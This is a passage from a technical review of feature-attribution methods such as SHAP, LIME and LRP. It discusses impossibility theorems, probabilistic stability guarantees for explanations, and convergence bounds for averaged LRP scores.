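Several cases fall outside the theorem. The scores do answer these questions for linear models, and plain gradients reliably show whether the output reacts to a small enough change. As stated, the theorem also doesn't cover LRP, whose scores add up to the output itself rather than to a difference from a baseline, or features with only a few possible values, such as a word that is either present or absent. Integrated gradients do operate on continuous embeddings, but few users want to know what would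 happen if one dimension of an embedding increased.

A similar problem can still occur with words. Suppose one classifier outputs 1 if either of two words is present, and another adds 0.5 for each word present. In a text that contains both words, SHAP gives each word 0.5 for both classifiers. Removing one word doesn't change the first classifier's output but halves the second's. As Bilodeau and colleagues advise, the simplest way to find out how a model would respond to a change is to change the input and run the model again.

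Two retrained classifiers can have the same SHAP values and react differently to an edit, which makes stable explanations weaker evidence that the models are similar. The proof also shows that models can behave identically around an input but have different attribution scores, so unstable scores don't show that the models react differently to small edits.

### How often a prediction survives extra words

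Some guarantees are possible if stability is defined by the model's prediction instead of the attribution scores. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) turn an explanation into a selection of features, such as the ten highest-scoring words. They mask everything else and record the model's prediction. Then they restore up to $r$ of the masked features and check whether the prediction stays the same. An explanation has "hard" stability if no such addition changes the prediction. "Soft" stability is the share of possible additions that leave it unchanged.

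In one image example, the parts that LIME selected were enough for a network to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but restoring three more parts changed the prediction to "coral reef".

Checking every addition quickly becomes impractical. For a 50-word text with ten selected words, there are 10,701 ways to restore up to three of the others. Jin and colleagues instead draw $N$ additions at random and use the observed share as an estimate. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true share with probability at least $1-\delta$, they need

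$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating the share of additions that leave the prediction unchanged, to within 5 percentage points and with 95% confidence, takes 738 runs of the classifier, regardless of the length of the text or the attribution method. If none of just 59 sampled additions changes the prediction, one can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of additions would change it. Jin and colleagues call this certifying hard stability, but a rare addition could still change the prediction.

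They also prove that averaging a classifier's outputs over randomly masked copies of the input improves a lower bound on the soft stability rate. However, the averaging changes the classifier, and too much masking makes it less accurate. They test their procedure on language tasks as well as images.

The guarantee does not cover whether the scores are right or would stay the same. If a classifier needs only one of "superb" and "wonderful" to classify a review as favourable, and no other word affects it, selecting either word alone gives a perfect stability rate, so two explanations that share no words can both pass. Selecting the entire text also passes, because there is nothing left to add. The procedure is most useful for checking whether a short list of words is enough for the prediction, though the usual doubts about masked texts still apply.

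### Bounds on averaged LRP scores

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, proved how quickly an average of LRP explanations converges. The average is taken over many randomly altered versions of one input, such as an image with slightly different colours, while the model stays fixed. As the number of versions $m$ grows, the error of the average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Gradients converge at the same rate, so the difference between the two methods depends on the range of values that a single score can take.

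The main result concerns a rule called LRP-$\beta$, which handles positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left[(1+\beta)\frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (x_k w_{kj})^+} - \beta\,\frac{(x_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_k (x_k w_{kj})^-}\right] R_j$$

The superscripts keep only the positive or only the negative values. Each fraction lies between 0 and 1 however large the weights are. If the total relevance is 1, the range of possible scores in a network of $n$ layers is therefore at most

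$$2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1}$$

for $\beta > 0$, and 1 for $\beta = 0$. The corresponding bounds for gradients and for the epsilon rule depend on the size of the weights. Binder and colleagues also derive a bound for another rule, LRP-$\gamma$, if its parameter $\gamma$ is large enough to keep the denominator away from zero.

For $\beta = 0$, 185 altered inputs are enough to estimate a score to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. That margin is five times the average score in a 50-word text, which would be 0.02. A margin of 0.01 requires 18,445 inputs. For $\beta = 1$ and three layers, the range is 48, and the number of inputs required grows with the square of the range. The proof therefore gives practical guarantees only when $\beta$ is zero or the network is very shallow, although real averages may converge much faster than the bound guarantees.

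With $\beta = 0$, the rule is the $z^+$ rule, which Sixt and colleagues criticised because it gives nearly the same explanation for every class. Binder and colleagues see the independence from the weights as a form of robustness, and suggest that it explains why LRP explanations change so little when researchers randomise a model's weights. But an explanation should depend on what the weights compute, so there is a known reason to doubt this rule even though it has the strongest guarantee of convergence.

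The proof covers fully connected and convolutional layers but not attention, so it doesn't apply to CP-LRP, AttnLRP or Chefer's version on BERT. It also doesn't cover retraining. But for the networks it covers, the bound is the same whatever the weights are, so an average over independently trained models would converge at the same guaranteed rate.

### Every method, or one model explained alone

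Two of the impossibility theorems apply to every attribution method. The first shows that if retrained models order two words differently, no method can produce one complete ranking that agrees with all of them. Improving LRP or SHAP can't change this, because the proof doesn't depend on how the scores are computed. The second shows that for some models with continuous inputs, no method can provide both continuity and recourse. Averaging over models may not help, because the averaged model may have the same problem. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues applies only to complete and linear methods, and users can avoid its limits by testing the model directly.

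Retraining unavoidably changes explanations only when each explanation is faithful to a single model and the models differ. A developer who wants to know which words models usually learn to rely on for a task can average explanations over many models and accept some ties between words. Someone whose text was rejected by a particular classifier needs an explanation of that classifier. None of these theorems prevents that explanation from being accurate, or from being the same every time someone computes it.
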